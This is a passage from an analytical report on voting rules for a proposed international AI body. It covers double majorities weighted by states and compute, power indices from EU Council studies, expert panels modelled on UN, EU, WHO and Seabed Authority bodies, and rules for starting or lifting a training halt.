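| Before the exchange | A, D, F and G: 4 states, 52% of capped votes, wins | B, C, E and F: 4 states, 51%, wins |
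| After D and G swap places with B | A, B and F: 3 states, loses | C, D, E, F and G: 30%, loses |

Suppose a single set of weights gave all four results. Both winning coalitions would meet the quota, so their combined weight would be at least twice the quota. Exchanging members between them doesn't change that combined weight. But both coalitions lose after the exchange, so their combined weight would also have to be less than twice the quota, which is a contradiction.

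The dimension of a voting rule is the smallest number of weighted votes needed to reproduce the rule when a motion must win all of them. The capped double majority has dimension two, as do federal lawmaking in the United States and the procedure for amending Canada's constitution. In 1995 the mathematician Alan Taylor knew of no real voting system with a dimension of three or more. Researchers later found two, the Legislative Council of Hong Kong and the EU Council under the Treaty of Nice.

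The EU's present rule, which took effect under the Treaty of Lisbon, is far more complicated by this standard. Its two counts alone would have a dimension of at most two, but the clause that requires four states for a block adds a few winning coalitions, and no pair of weighted votes can represent the resulting rule. Using 2014 populations, Kurz and Napel proved that the dimension is at least seven. They found seven losing coalitions and showed that any weighted vote that passes every coalition the EU rule passes must also pass at least one of any two of these seven. Defeating all seven therefore takes at least seven weighted votes. They could also write the rule as a combination of 13,368 weighted votes, so the dimension is at most that number, and they asked other researchers to close the gap between the two bounds.

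Chen, Cheung and Ng (2019), in *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system*, reduced the upper limit on the dimension to 24 for the 2014 populations and 25 for those of 2016 to 2018. Kober and Weltge (2020), in *Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules*, raised the lower limit to eight using a set of 15 losing coalitions that no seven weighted votes could together reject. These results leave the exact dimension unknown, and it depends on which countries are members. When Chen, Cheung and Ng removed the United Kingdom from the 2018 figures, their upper limit rose to 1,362.

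Votes are easy to count even under a rule with a high dimension. An EU official only needs to check the number of states in favour, their share of the population, and whether fewer than four states withheld support. For an AI treaty, dimension matters if someone proposes replacing the two counts with a single table of weights for simplicity. An exact table exists while one country holds most of the compute. If that country's share fell below half, the table would start to give wrong results, and there might be no correct replacement.

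### Index studies of the EU Council

Petróczy and Csató calculated exact Shapley–Shubik indices for the EU's 27 members under population quotas from 51 to 80 per cent and state quotas from 11 to 20. Under the current rule, large countries' shares of power are fairly close to their shares of population. Germany has 18.6 per cent of the population and 17.9 per cent of the power, though Poland has 8.4 per cent of the population and only 6.8 per cent of the power. Small countries have much more power relative to their population, and Malta's share of power is nearly seven times its share of population. Twenty states have a larger share of power than of population, but together they contain only a quarter of the EU's people.

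The EU Council's passage probability is 13.2 per cent, against 33 per cent for the seven-state body, because the EU's quotas are higher. The figure is useful for comparing one rule with another, but it does not forecast how often the Council reaches agreement, since ministers adopt most laws by consensus and the European Commission seldom proposes something that it expects most governments to reject. The Franco-German proposal of 60 per cent for both quotas would have cut the probability to 8.4 per cent, while shifting power strongly towards small countries. An earlier policy brief from CEPS (2009), a Brussels research institute, recommended the same quotas because they would greatly reduce the concentration of power. If both findings hold, a government that wanted a more equal Council would have to accept one that passes fewer motions.

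Lowering both quotas slightly, to 61 per cent of the population and 14 states, would raise the passage probability to 20.8 per cent, and no country would lose more than 2 per cent of its present power. Lowering them to 57 per cent and 13 states would raise it to 30.1 per cent, and the largest loss, Germany's, would be 3.2 per cent. Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise settle the balance between the chambers first and then move both quotas together to make decisions easier or harder. However, Petróczy and Csató found that every rule that made passage easier reduced the power of either most countries or countries with most of the population.

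Changes in membership can upset the balance without anyone intending it. Kirsch and his co-authors used the Banzhaf measure, rescaled to add up to 100 per cent, to study the effect of Brexit. One might expect every remaining country to gain when a large member leaves. Poland gained more than 28 per cent, but the smallest countries lost power, and Malta lost more than 4 per cent. (The paper puts the number of losers at seven in one place and eight in another.)

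Part of the reason is rounding. A quota of 55 per cent meant 16 of 28 states before Brexit and 15 of 27 afterwards, so the share of states needed to pass a law fell from 57.1 to 55.6 per cent. Small countries get most of their power from the state count. When the quota was kept at 16 in the paper's calculation, the result reversed, and small countries gained power while large ones lost it. An AI body that expected members to join gradually would face such jumps repeatedly, and its drafters could at least publish the numbers for each likely membership size.

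#### What counts as a fair share

Whether the EU distributes voting power fairly depends on which power index is used. Penrose argued that a citizen's chance of deciding a national vote shrinks roughly with the square root of the country's population. To give all citizens equal influence, each government's power should grow with the square root of its population. In *The double majority voting rule of the EU Reform Treaty*, Leech and Aziz found that the double majority fell short of giving every citizen's vote equal value in every case they tested, first with the candidate countries of the time and then with several hypothetical enlargements.

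Petróczy and Csató reject the square-root standard, relying on a later result that assumes citizens of the same country tend to agree with one another more than with foreigners. Under that assumption, a government's Shapley–Shubik index should be proportional to its population, and the current rule comes much closer to meeting this standard than the square-root one.

Neither argument applies to a compute chamber, because both are about the equality of people and such a chamber weights votes by chips. The case for weighting by compute is about who must carry out a halt, and no published index study gives a standard for how much power those parties should have.

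### Proposals for the UN and the IMF

O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations*, recommended a double majority with both quotas at 50 per cent for ordinary decisions in international bodies. They took the idea from a Jewish community in seventeenth-century Moravia, where a candidate for a post needed the support of most members, and those supporters had to pay most of the tithes. In one case, 40 of 45 members backed a candidate, but the other five, a rich man and his relations, paid 60 per cent of the tithes. Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal upheld the rule, which allowed the five to block the candidate.

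Peleg proved in 1991 that a double-majority rule based on headcount and contributions always distributes power at least as equally as a vote weighted by contributions alone. It is also at least as favourable to large members as a vote by headcount. Other ways of helping small members have no such guarantee, as two examples show.

Many international banks give each member an equal number of "basic votes" and allot the rest by size. Suppose five members have sizes in the ratio 3 : 4 : 4 : 4 : 10, and a motion needs 51 of 100 votes to pass. If they divide all the votes by size, they have 12, 16, 16, 16 and 40, and the smallest member's vote decides the outcome in 2 of the 16 ways the others can vote. If they share 25 votes equally and divide 75 by size, they have 14, 17, 17, 17 and 35. The smallest member then has more votes, but its vote never decides the outcome. Under the double majority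 that O'Neill and Peleg favour, which requires three of the five members and 51 of the original votes, its vote would decide the outcome in 4 of the 16 cases.

A guaranteed minimum can also strengthen the largest member. Suppose four members have 1, 2, 2 and 6 votes, and a motion needs 8. The largest is decisive in 6 of the 8 possible patterns of the others' votes. If a reform raises the smallest member to 2 votes and leaves the quota at 8, the largest becomes decisive in 7 patterns, because it has one more possible partner. The two middle members each become decisive in 1 pattern instead of 2. Drafters who want to protect small states within the compute chamber, perhaps with a minimum weight for every member, should therefore calculate whether such a rule would help them. The effect is less likely in a large body, as O'Neill and Peleg say about basic votes.

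O'Neill and Peleg also applied their rule to recorded UN votes and found it only slightly more conservative than a simple majority of states. This result is much more favourable to the double majority than the fall from 50 to 33 per cent in the seven-state body. They prefer to weight votes by contributions, and no government pays close to 60 per cent of the UN's budget, so their two counts would agree more often than a count of states and a count weighted by compute. Governments also do not vote at random, which separately affects the result.

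At the International Monetary Fund, where votes are weighted by financial quota, reformers have proposed a double majority for the Executive Board, which takes most decisions. Strand and Rapkin (2012), in *Voting Power Implications of a Double Majority Voting Procedure*, compared several ways to implement one and simulated how it would change members' relative influence. The reform could have little or no effect if the second majority counts Board members, known as chairs, who often represent a group of countries. The Bretton Woods Project (2014), a campaign group that follows the Fund and the World Bank, supported a second majority of member states and objected to counting chairs, because the advanced economies would keep 50 per cent of the chairs. An AI body with a small elected council would face the same problem if it counted seats instead of states.

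### When members vote together

All the calculations that treat voting patterns as equally likely assume that governments vote independently and that each is as likely to vote yes as no. *Voting in the European Union* stresses that the Banzhaf index measures potential power, since some coalitions are much more likely than others in practice. The assumption is defensible when a treaty may last for decades and nobody knows who will be allied with whom, but it describes any particular vote poorly.

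The mathematician Philip Straffin suggested an alternative that reflects how some proposals are popular with everyone and some with hardly anyone. He drew one probability at random for each proposal and let every member vote yes with that probability. A member's chance of being decisive then equals its Shapley–Shubik index, which is why Petróczy and Csató prefer that index for the EU.

In the seven-state body, Straffin's assumption makes every number of yes votes from zero to seven equally likely. With four yes votes, A is among them four times in seven; with five, five times in seven; and so on. A proposal therefore passes under the double majority with probability (4/7 + 5/7 + 6/7 + 7/7) ÷ 8, or 39 per cent instead of 33. Under a simple majority of compute, the probability stays at 50 per cent. The more governments tend to agree, the less the second count reduces the chance of passage,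 which may partly explain why O'Neill and Peleg found so small a difference in the UN's records.

Blocs can change the result much more. Suppose D, E, F and G always vote together. That leaves four independent voters (A, B, C and the bloc) and 16 possible voting patterns. A and the bloc together have five states and 72 per cent of the compute, so they can pass anything. A, B and C are only three states, so they can pass nothing without the bloc.

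| | Independent votes | D, E, F and G vote together |
|---|---|---|
| Passage probability | 42/128 = 33% | 4/16 = 25% |
| A's preventive power | 100% | 100% |
| B's and C's preventive power | 24% each | 0% |
| Preventive power of D to G | 24% each | 100% as a bloc |

B holds a fifth of the compute and has no influence on any decision, while four states with 12 per cent between them have a veto. A two-thirds quota on compute alone would be much less sensitive to such an alliance. The bloc's preventive power would be only 14 per cent, because A could reach the quota with B or C. Other alliances would make decisions easier to pass. If F and G always followed A, the double majority would need only one more state, and the passage probability would rise to 47 per cent. A's preventive power is 100 per cent in every version, because it depends only on the rule.

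Strand and Rapkin tested what would happen if IMF members formed regional voting blocs. According to the summary in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), the United States kept dominant voting power in nearly all scenarios, though a united European bloc could rival or surpass it.

In a 193-member AI body, the bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together at the UN would be large enough to decide the state count if all its members voted the same way. A motion would then need the support of the bloc and the United States, and no other government's vote would matter. The bloc's members disagree about AI, so complete unity is unlikely. But the coin-toss figures leave out any such alliance, so they probably overstate the power of middle-sized countries outside the bloc.

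## Adding a chamber of experts

The state chamber and the compute chamber both count governments' votes. An expert panel adds voters who control neither territory nor data centres, so its effect depends on what happens when the panel and the governments disagree. The table lists four possible roles for a panel, from weakest to strongest, in a body that could declare that a capability trigger has been crossed.

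| Role of the panel | Panel finds a crossing, states do not | States find a crossing, panel does not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | No declaration | Declaration |
| Sole right to propose | No declaration | No declaration, because nobody can table a motion |
| Concurring vote | No declaration | No declaration |
| Finding stands unless states overturn it | Declaration, unless enough states vote to overturn it | Depends on whether states may act without a finding |

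A panel that only advises cannot block a declaration. A panel with the sole right to propose, or with a concurring vote, can block one but still needs the states' votes to pass one. If the panel's finding stands unless states vote to overturn it, the panel can bring about a declaration without their votes, and the states that object must gather enough votes to stop it.

### Panels that only advise

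The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the least power. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research a year. The panel can add thematic briefs, and its co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year. Military AI is outside its remit. Governments could declare a trigger crossed without the panel's agreement, and if the panel were convinced of the danger, it could only publish its view. Existing research would also be a poor basis for a finding about a model that its developer had not released. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review in the session that opens in September 2027.

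The emergency committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) advises the Director-General, who decides under the International Health Regulations whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern, the main form of international outbreak alert. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice, along with information from the affected country, the scientific evidence and the risk of spread, but the committee can neither stop a declaration nor force one. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's fifteen members opposed it.

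In May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda before the committee had met. allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* quotes him as saying that no Director-General had done this before. The regulations allow it if the affected government agrees that there is an emergency, in which case the Director-General needs the committee's views only on what to recommend. If the government and the Director-General have not agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General must get the committee's views on whether there is an emergency, but still makes the decision.

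Health authorities had reported about 500 suspected cases and 130 suspected deaths when Tedros declared the emergency. By mid-November the totals were above 11,300 cases and 5,500 deaths, according to Anews' *WHO says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains public health emergency* (2026), and he kept the emergency in force on the committee's recommendation. The early declaration looks right in hindsight, and waiting for the committee would have delayed it by a day or two. But governments probably find it easier to leave the decision to one person because WHO's recommendations, unlike an order to stop training AI models, do not bind them.

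The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can attach a deadline to its advice. It can send a qualified alert, a formal warning about a possible systemic risk, to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, which is 31 votes out of 60. Thirty members can therefore block an alert by voting no or not voting.

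The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request documents, evaluate the model or take measures against it, and it can close the alert without doing any of these. It can ask for more information before it decides, and it can open a case without an alert. A majority of the panel can therefore require the Office to decide on an alert, but it can't choose the decision or prevent the Office from acting.

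### The sole right to propose

If only the panel can propose a motion, it can block a declaration by not proposing one. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model has crossed a defined level, the states can do little except accept or refuse the motion, so the result is the same as if the panel had a concurring vote. The sole right to propose differs from a concurring vote when the motion has content to draft.

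In the earlier example about the length of a halt, A would accept anything under eight months and the state chamber anything under 24. If only the panel could draft the motion, a panel that wanted seven months would get seven, although A would have preferred four and the states twelve. A panel that wanted ten would have to settle for just under eight. This assumes that the states cannot amend the motion. If they can, the panel can still withhold a motion but loses much of its control over the text.

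The International Seabed Authority gives something like this right to a committee of financial specialists. Its treaty texts require the Assembly and the Council to base financial and budgetary decisions on the Finance Committee's recommendations (International Seabed Authority, 2025). The European Commission has a stronger version for most EU laws, because it alone can propose them and ministers need unanimity to amend a proposal without its agreement. The Commission is only a partial precedent because it is a political body, not a panel of scientists.

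A panel may also fail to propose anything because its members are divided or slow. If the panel makes no proposal within a set number of days, a treaty could let the states vote without one from the panel. Under this rule, the panel would have a temporary veto, long enough for it to examine the evidence.

### A concurring vote

An expert panel is a full chamber when decisions also require its approval. None of the UN, EU, WHO and Seabed Authority panels has this power, perhaps because governments dislike letting appointees veto their decisions.

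If the panel must agree to both starting and ending a halt, it can block either one. A panel majority could then keep a halt in force after every government wants to lift it. Drafters could limit the panel's veto to one of these decisions by giving it a vote on starting a halt but only an advisory role in ending one, or the reverse. The panel's own quota determines how many members can block a motion. In a panel of fifteen, eight members can block if the quota is a simple majority, but six can if it is two-thirds.

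### Findings that stand unless states overturn them

The Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission is the most powerful of the existing expert bodies. The treaty gives it fifteen members, though the Council can enlarge it. The commission decides by majority vote whether to recommend approval of a company's or government's plan of work, which sets out the exploration or mining it proposes. If the commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of the Council's members present and voting, including a majority in each of its four chambers, vote to reject it. If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

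A recommendation therefore greatly reduces the support a plan needs. Suppose that all 36 Council members vote, and only two states support a plan, both in the same four-member chamber. If the commission has recommended the plan, it goes ahead over the other 34 members' objections, because rejection needs a majority in every chamber and only two of the four members in that chamber voted to reject. If the commission has made no recommendation or has advised against the plan, the Council can still approve it under its ordinary voting rule, but that takes at least 24 votes.

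The 1982 treaty gave the commission even more power. If a member objected to a recommended plan, the Council first tried conciliation. It could then reject the plan only by consensus among its members, excluding any state that had applied or sponsored the applicant, so one other state could save a plan that all the rest opposed. The 1994 agreement replaced this rule with the present one.

In an AI body, the panel's finding that a model had crossed a trigger might begin a halt unless the states overturned it. Suppose that overturning a finding in the seven-state body takes the same double majority of four states and more than half of the compute. A, with 60 per cent of the compute, could then protect a finding alone, as could any four other states together. A could block a finding alone under a concurring vote. If each government voted by coin toss, a finding would survive 86 of the 128 voting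 patterns, or 67 per cent. Under a concurring vote, the states would endorse it in only 42 patterns, or 33 per cent.

The Seabed Authority's rule favours the activity it regulates, since the experts' approval lets mining proceed. In AI, a panel that had to approve each large training run would be a closer parallel than one that could start a halt, and developers would probably prefer it.

### How a second judgement changes the errors

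Suppose, using invented figures, that the experts would flag 90 per cent of real crossings and 10 per cent of false ones. The states, whose votes also reflect politics and commerce, would flag 70 per cent of real crossings and 20 per cent of false ones. If the two chambers judge independently, given whether the crossing is real, a rule that requires both to agree declares 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 per cent of real crossings and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of false ones. A rule that accepts either chamber's judgement misses a real crossing only when both miss it, so it declares 1 − (0.1 × 0.3) = 97 per cent of real crossings, but also 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28 per cent of false ones.

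The example also assumes that, under a rule where the panel's finding stands unless the states overturn it, the states would overturn 10 per cent of correct findings and half of mistaken ones, and could not declare a crossing themselves. The table applies each rule to 100 suspected crossings, of which 20 are real.

| Rule | Real crossings declared | False ones declared | Missed triggers, of 20 | Needless halts, of 80 |
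|---|---|---|---|---|
| States alone | 70% | 20% | 6 | 16 |
| Panel alone | 90% | 10% | 2 | 8 |
| Both must agree | 63% | 2% | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Either is enough | 97% | 28% | 0.6 | 22.4 |
| Panel's finding, unless states overturn it | 81% | 5% | 3.8 | 4 |

Requiring both the states and the panel to agree before a halt almost eliminates needless halts, but it misses more than a third of real crossings, which is more than the states alone would miss. Compared with leaving the decision to the panel, it avoids 6.4 needless halts and misses 5.4 more crossings, so someone who thinks a missed crossing is at least 1.2 times as bad as a needless halt should prefer the panel alone. Halting when either the states or the panel calls for it prevents 1.4 misses but adds 14.4 needless halts, so it improves on the panel alone only if a missed crossing is more than about ten times as bad as a needless halt.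 Some people who worry about catastrophe from AI would accept that trade-off.

On these figures, the panel is better than the states at both tasks, so accuracy is only a limited reason to give states a vote. The better reasons are that governments must carry out a halt, and that whether its benefits outweigh its harms is not a technical question.

The ratio of needless to correct halts also depends on how many suspected crossings are real. If only 2 of the 100 suspected cases were real, requiring both judgements would still produce about two needless halts for every 1.3 correct ones.

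#### When the two judgements are related

The panel and the governments would probably read the same test results, and many governments would have nothing else to go on except the panel's report. Their mistakes would then tend to coincide. If the experts say yes with probability *p* and the states with probability *q*, the probability that both do is

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)),

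where *r* is the correlation between the two votes. It is zero when they are independent. The formula applies separately to real and false crossings.

| How closely the votes move together | Both must agree: real, false | Either is enough: real, false |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63%, 2% | 97%, 28% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 67%, 6% | 93%, 24% |
| As closely as possible | 70%, 10% | 90%, 20% |

Even a modest correlation almost triples the rate of needless halts when both must agree. In the extreme case, requiring both is worse than leaving the decision to the panel, which would catch 90 per cent of real crossings with the same 10 per cent of false ones. Accepting either is then also worse than the panel alone. The second judgement helps only if it adds information to the first.

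Governments that distrust the panel may also tend to oppose whatever it finds. A rule that requires both chambers to agree could then catch as few as 60 per cent of real crossings, though it would produce hardly any needless halts.

A treaty can make the states' judgements more independent of the panel's by giving states their own evaluators, or by having governments record a provisional view before they see the panel's. Giving the panel the sole right to propose would make them less independent, because states would vote only on cases the panel had already endorsed.

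### What a panel does to the states' power

The experts cast their own votes, so if they vote independently of the states, the probability that a proposal passes both chambers is the product of the probabilities that it passes each one. Requiring approval from a panel that votes yes half the time then lowers the seven-state body's probability of passing a proposal under the double majority from 33 to 16 per cent.

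Every state's Banzhaf measure halves too. A state's vote can change the result only when the panel approves, which happens half the time, so A's measure falls from 66 to 33 per cent and each other state's from 16 to 8. More generally, each state's measure is multiplied by the probability that the panel approves.

The states' preventive power does not change, because the number of winning coalitions and the number that a state could defeat by leaving shrink in the same proportion. A still has 100 per cent and each of the others 24 per cent. The panel, as a unit, also has 100 per cent.

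In a small panel, individual experts can be more powerful than most of the states. If five experts decide by majority, each is decisive when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible voting patterns. The panel's vote matters only when the states would pass the motion. Each expert therefore has a Banzhaf measure of 6/16 × 42/128, or 12 per cent, against 8 per cent for B. If the panel needed four votes out of five, it would approve a motion only 19 per cent of the time, and the body would pass 6 per cent of motions.

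An even-numbered panel is slightly less likely than an odd-numbered one to approve a proposal, because a tied vote fails. A panel of 40 that needed 21 votes would approve it in 44 per cent of possible voting patterns.

The multiplication also assumes that the panel votes independently of the states. If the panel always voted as A did, the states' scores and the 33 per cent passage probability would stay the same, because no motion passes without A. If the states can only overturn the panel's findings, their Banzhaf measures halve, as they do under a concurring vote, because they have nothing to overturn unless the panel makes a finding. The panel's own measure rises from 33 per cent under a concurring vote to 67 per cent.

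### Choosing the experts

Some of the power that a panel takes from governments goes to whoever selects its members. For the UN panel, the Secretary-General published an open call and recommended a single list of 40 names to the Assembly. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), there were more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and the list had two American and two Chinese members. The United States still complained that the selection was not transparent.

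The Assembly voted on the whole list, so no government could vote against an individual expert. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records Ukraine's allegation that he had close links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. A vote on each name would have let governments act on such concerns, but also let a majority remove any scientist whose views it disliked.

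At other bodies, different people choose the experts. The Seabed Authority's Council elects its technical commission from candidates nominated by states, with at most one from each state. The Council must consider geographical balance and special interests as well as competence. In the EU, the Commission appoints the panel after a public call, and normally takes between one and three nationals from each country in the European Economic Area.

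In the EU, the AI Office receives the expert panel's warnings and also has considerable control over the panel. It runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre. The secretariat identifies conflicts of interest, and the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only on the secretariat's proposal. The AI Office can also dismiss an expert who breaches the independence rules. This may be tolerable for an advisory panel, but it would be a poor model for one meant to check the office.

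#### Terms and conflicts of interest

Members of the UN panel serve for three years, and all their terms end on 11 February 2029. EU experts serve for two years and the Seabed Authority's for five, and both terms are renewable. Short terms keep technical knowledge current, which matters a lot in AI, but an expert who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single term of perhaps four years would weaken that motive, and replacing a quarter of the members each year would prevent governments from timing a motion for the month when the whole panel changed.

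Conflicts of interest are harder to handle, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. The UN requires candidates and members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests but does not exclude people from industry. Minkara, on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington, lists the private sector among the members' backgrounds. The EU is stricter and excludes anyone whose job or contract with an AI provider could affect their independence. It also publishes declarations of interest, which must cover close family. Members of the Seabed Authority's commission may have no financial interest in seabed mining.

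Disclosure seems enough for a panel that summarises research. The stricter rule is easier to defend for a panel whose vote could stop a company's training run and raise the value of its rivals. Such a panel could still hear from company staff without letting them vote. The EU's panel can already hold a hearing with outsiders if at least three members ask for one.

#### Access to evidence

The EU's panel can seek a developer's internal documents, but it needs the AI Office's approval. The rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, must first win the support of a third of the panel, or 20 of 60 members. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account, and can refuse it if it gives reasons. Only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may see the documents. An alert based on them would need 31 votes, and as few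 as three of those voters would have read them.

WHO's committee depends on the organisation it advises. WHO staff supplied the mpox committee's agenda and documents, though members could upload material to the same site, according to a WHO presentation (2023). Amendments to the regulations now require the Director-General to share the supporting evidence and the committee's composition with all member states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. This lets governments check afterwards what the committee saw, but it does not let the committee demand more.

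Access to the AI system matters more than the number of experts. If five experts are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right 94 per cent of the time. If all five rely on the same misleading test results from the developer, all five will be wrong. A panel with a binding vote would therefore need the right to run its own tests or send evaluators to run them. It would also need a rule for what happens if a developer refuses access. Treating refusal as grounds for a finding against the developer would give developers a reason to cooperate, but companies would object that a panel could then halt their work without evidence of danger.

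### The objection that governments would vote twice

If each of the seven states named one expert and told that expert how to vote, the panel would reach its majority of four exactly when the state chamber did. Requiring a concurring vote would then leave the passage probability at 33 per cent and the error rates at those of the states alone, 70 and 20 per cent in the earlier example. The public might still take the panel's agreement as scientific confirmation.

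Instructed experts do much more damage where the panel's finding stands unless states overturn it. The experts from D, E, F and G could declare a crossing by four votes to three. Overturning it would need four states and more than half of the compute, but only A, B and C would vote to do so. Four states with 12 per cent of the compute could therefore impose a halt on three states with 88 per cent. Letting a majority of compute overturn a finding by itself would solve this, but it would also let A cancel any finding alone.

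Defenders of expert panels can point to rules meant to stop experts taking instructions. Members of the UN and EU panels serve in a personal capacity, and EU experts may not delegate their responsibilities. Such rules are hard to enforce against a government that employs the expert at home. Secret ballots would help, because a government could not check whether its expert had obeyed. But they would also make experts harder to hold to account, so the panel would have to publish its reasons and the number of dissenters without naming them. The Seabed Authority's commission must already report fully on each plan and, where necessary, summarise its members' disagreements. When the UN panel was new, Britain urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

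Nationality limits are a more reliable protection. With at most two members from any country, a majority of a 40-member panel needs experts from at least eleven countries. The United States and China together would have at most a tenth of the seats, so neither could control the panel, however many chips it had. A large bloc still could, since the UN's bloc of 134 developing countries could in principle supply every member. Also limiting the seats for each region or negotiating group would reduce that risk, but it would extend the bargaining over groups to the choice of scientists.

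Another remedy is to take the appointments away from the states that will vote. An independent official could choose the members, as WHO's Director-General does for the emergency committee, or national science academies could elect them. Governments would then compete to influence the official or the academies, though this would be harder to do quietly than instructing their own nominees. A government that already distrusts the body is also unlikely to accept an adverse finding just because someone else picked the experts. The United States objected to the UN panel's selection even though an outside official had made it.

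A panel can be useful even if its experts are not perfectly independent. An expert who must sign a reasoned finding under their own name risks their professional reputation by denying clear test results, while a minister usually does not. Government instructions would matter most in ambiguous cases, where a treaty could require a larger majority of the panel. If five of the seven experts had to agree, the experts from the four smallest states could not issue a finding by themselves, but any three experts could block one.

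## Deciding which side needs the votes

Under most of the rules considered so far, developers are free to train unless enough members vote for a halt. The exception is an expert finding that stands unless states overturn it. A treaty could also require votes to lift a halt without relying on experts, by starting the halt automatically when a test result meets the definition of a capability trigger.

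In the seven-state body, a motion passes by double majority under 42 of the 128 possible voting patterns, whether it would begin a halt or lift one. An automatic halt therefore continues under the other 86. A veto can only preserve the default outcome, so A cannot use its veto to end an automatic halt, even though A may want it to end more than any other member.

Each added chamber strengthens the default, whatever it is. The table adds a panel that votes independently and says yes half the time.

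| Majorities required | Chance that a halt begins, if starting needs the votes | Chance that an automatic halt survives a vote to lift it | Average number of votes before members lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States only | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| States and compute | 33% | 67% | 3 |
| States, compute and panel | 16% | 84% | 6 |

If members voted every three months, the average automatic halt would last about six, nine or eighteen months. These averages assume that each government tosses a new coin at every vote. Real governments change their minds slowly, so a halt that survived one vote would probably survive the next, and without a time limit it could last for years.

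### Either majority or both

Suppose a motion passes if it wins either count. Of the 128 patterns, 64 win the compute count, 64 win the state count and 42 win both, so 64 + 64 − 42 = 86 win at least one. An automatic halt also survives in 86 patterns. When all seven states vote yes or no, each count has a winner, because neither the states nor the compute can divide evenly. The halt's supporters therefore win at least one count exactly when its opponents fail to win both, so "begin a halt if either majority wants it" and "halt unless both majorities object" are the same rule.

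When both majorities are required, A has 100 per cent of preventive power and 49 per cent of initiating power. When either is enough, A has 49 per cent of preventive power and 100 per cent of initiating power, so it can start a halt alone but cannot always prevent one.

A treaty also has to set the rule for lifting a halt. The halt's supporters win both counts in 42 voting patterns, and its opponents win both in another 42. In the remaining 44, each camp wins one count, and the rules differ in how they treat these patterns.

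| To begin a halt | To lift it | When each camp wins one count |
|---|---|---|
| Both majorities | Both majorities | Whatever is already in force continues |
| Either majority | Both majorities | A halt begins and stays |
| Both majorities | Either majority | No halt begins, and an existing one ends |
| Either majority | Either majority | Each camp can undo the other's decision |

If either majority can start a halt but lifting it takes both, opponents of the halt need both majorities in every vote. The outcome then depends on what members want now. If starting and lifting a halt each take both majorities, the outcome also depends on history, and a halt that members voted for in a panic can outlast the panic. The drawback of the first rule is that the four smallest states, with 12 per cent of the compute, could stop training everywhere and keep it stopped for as long as they stayed united.

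### Inspections, trade rulings and emergency orders

An inspection, like a halt, burdens its target and loses much of its value if members take weeks to approve it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site in another member state. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, allows the 41-member Executive Council to stop one only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours. They must also consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping an inspection therefore takes 31 votes, so it goes ahead if eleven members don't vote against it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so if both sit on the Council, only nine of the other 39 need to withhold their votes.

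The convention deals with false alarms afterwards. The Council reviews the inspectors' report, and if the accuser abused the procedure, it considers whether that state should pay some of the cost. No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so the rule is untested. It made inspections very hard to block but did not make governments willing to accuse each other, which would not be necessary for an AI halt that began with a test result.

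Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the state requesting an inspection needs the votes. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the 51-member Executive Council has 96 hours to decide on a request, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. Any 22 members can therefore stop an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away. An evenly divided council would block a nuclear inspection but let a chemical one go ahead. Once an inspection begins, the burden of winning votes shifts several times.

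| Decision | Votes needed, of 51 | If too few members vote for it |
|---|---|---|
| Begin an inspection | 30 | No inspection |
| Stop it after the first progress report | 26 | It continues |
| Allow drilling | 26 | No drilling |
| Extend it by up to 70 days beyond the usual 60 | 26 | It ends on time |
| Continue after the inspectors recommend ending it | 34 | It ends early |

Other decisions of substance need two-thirds of the Council, or 34 votes, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty. It is therefore slightly easier to begin an inspection than to pass most other decisions, and much easier to continue one. None of these votes has taken place, because the treaty is not in force. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, counted eight states that still needed to ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in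 2023.

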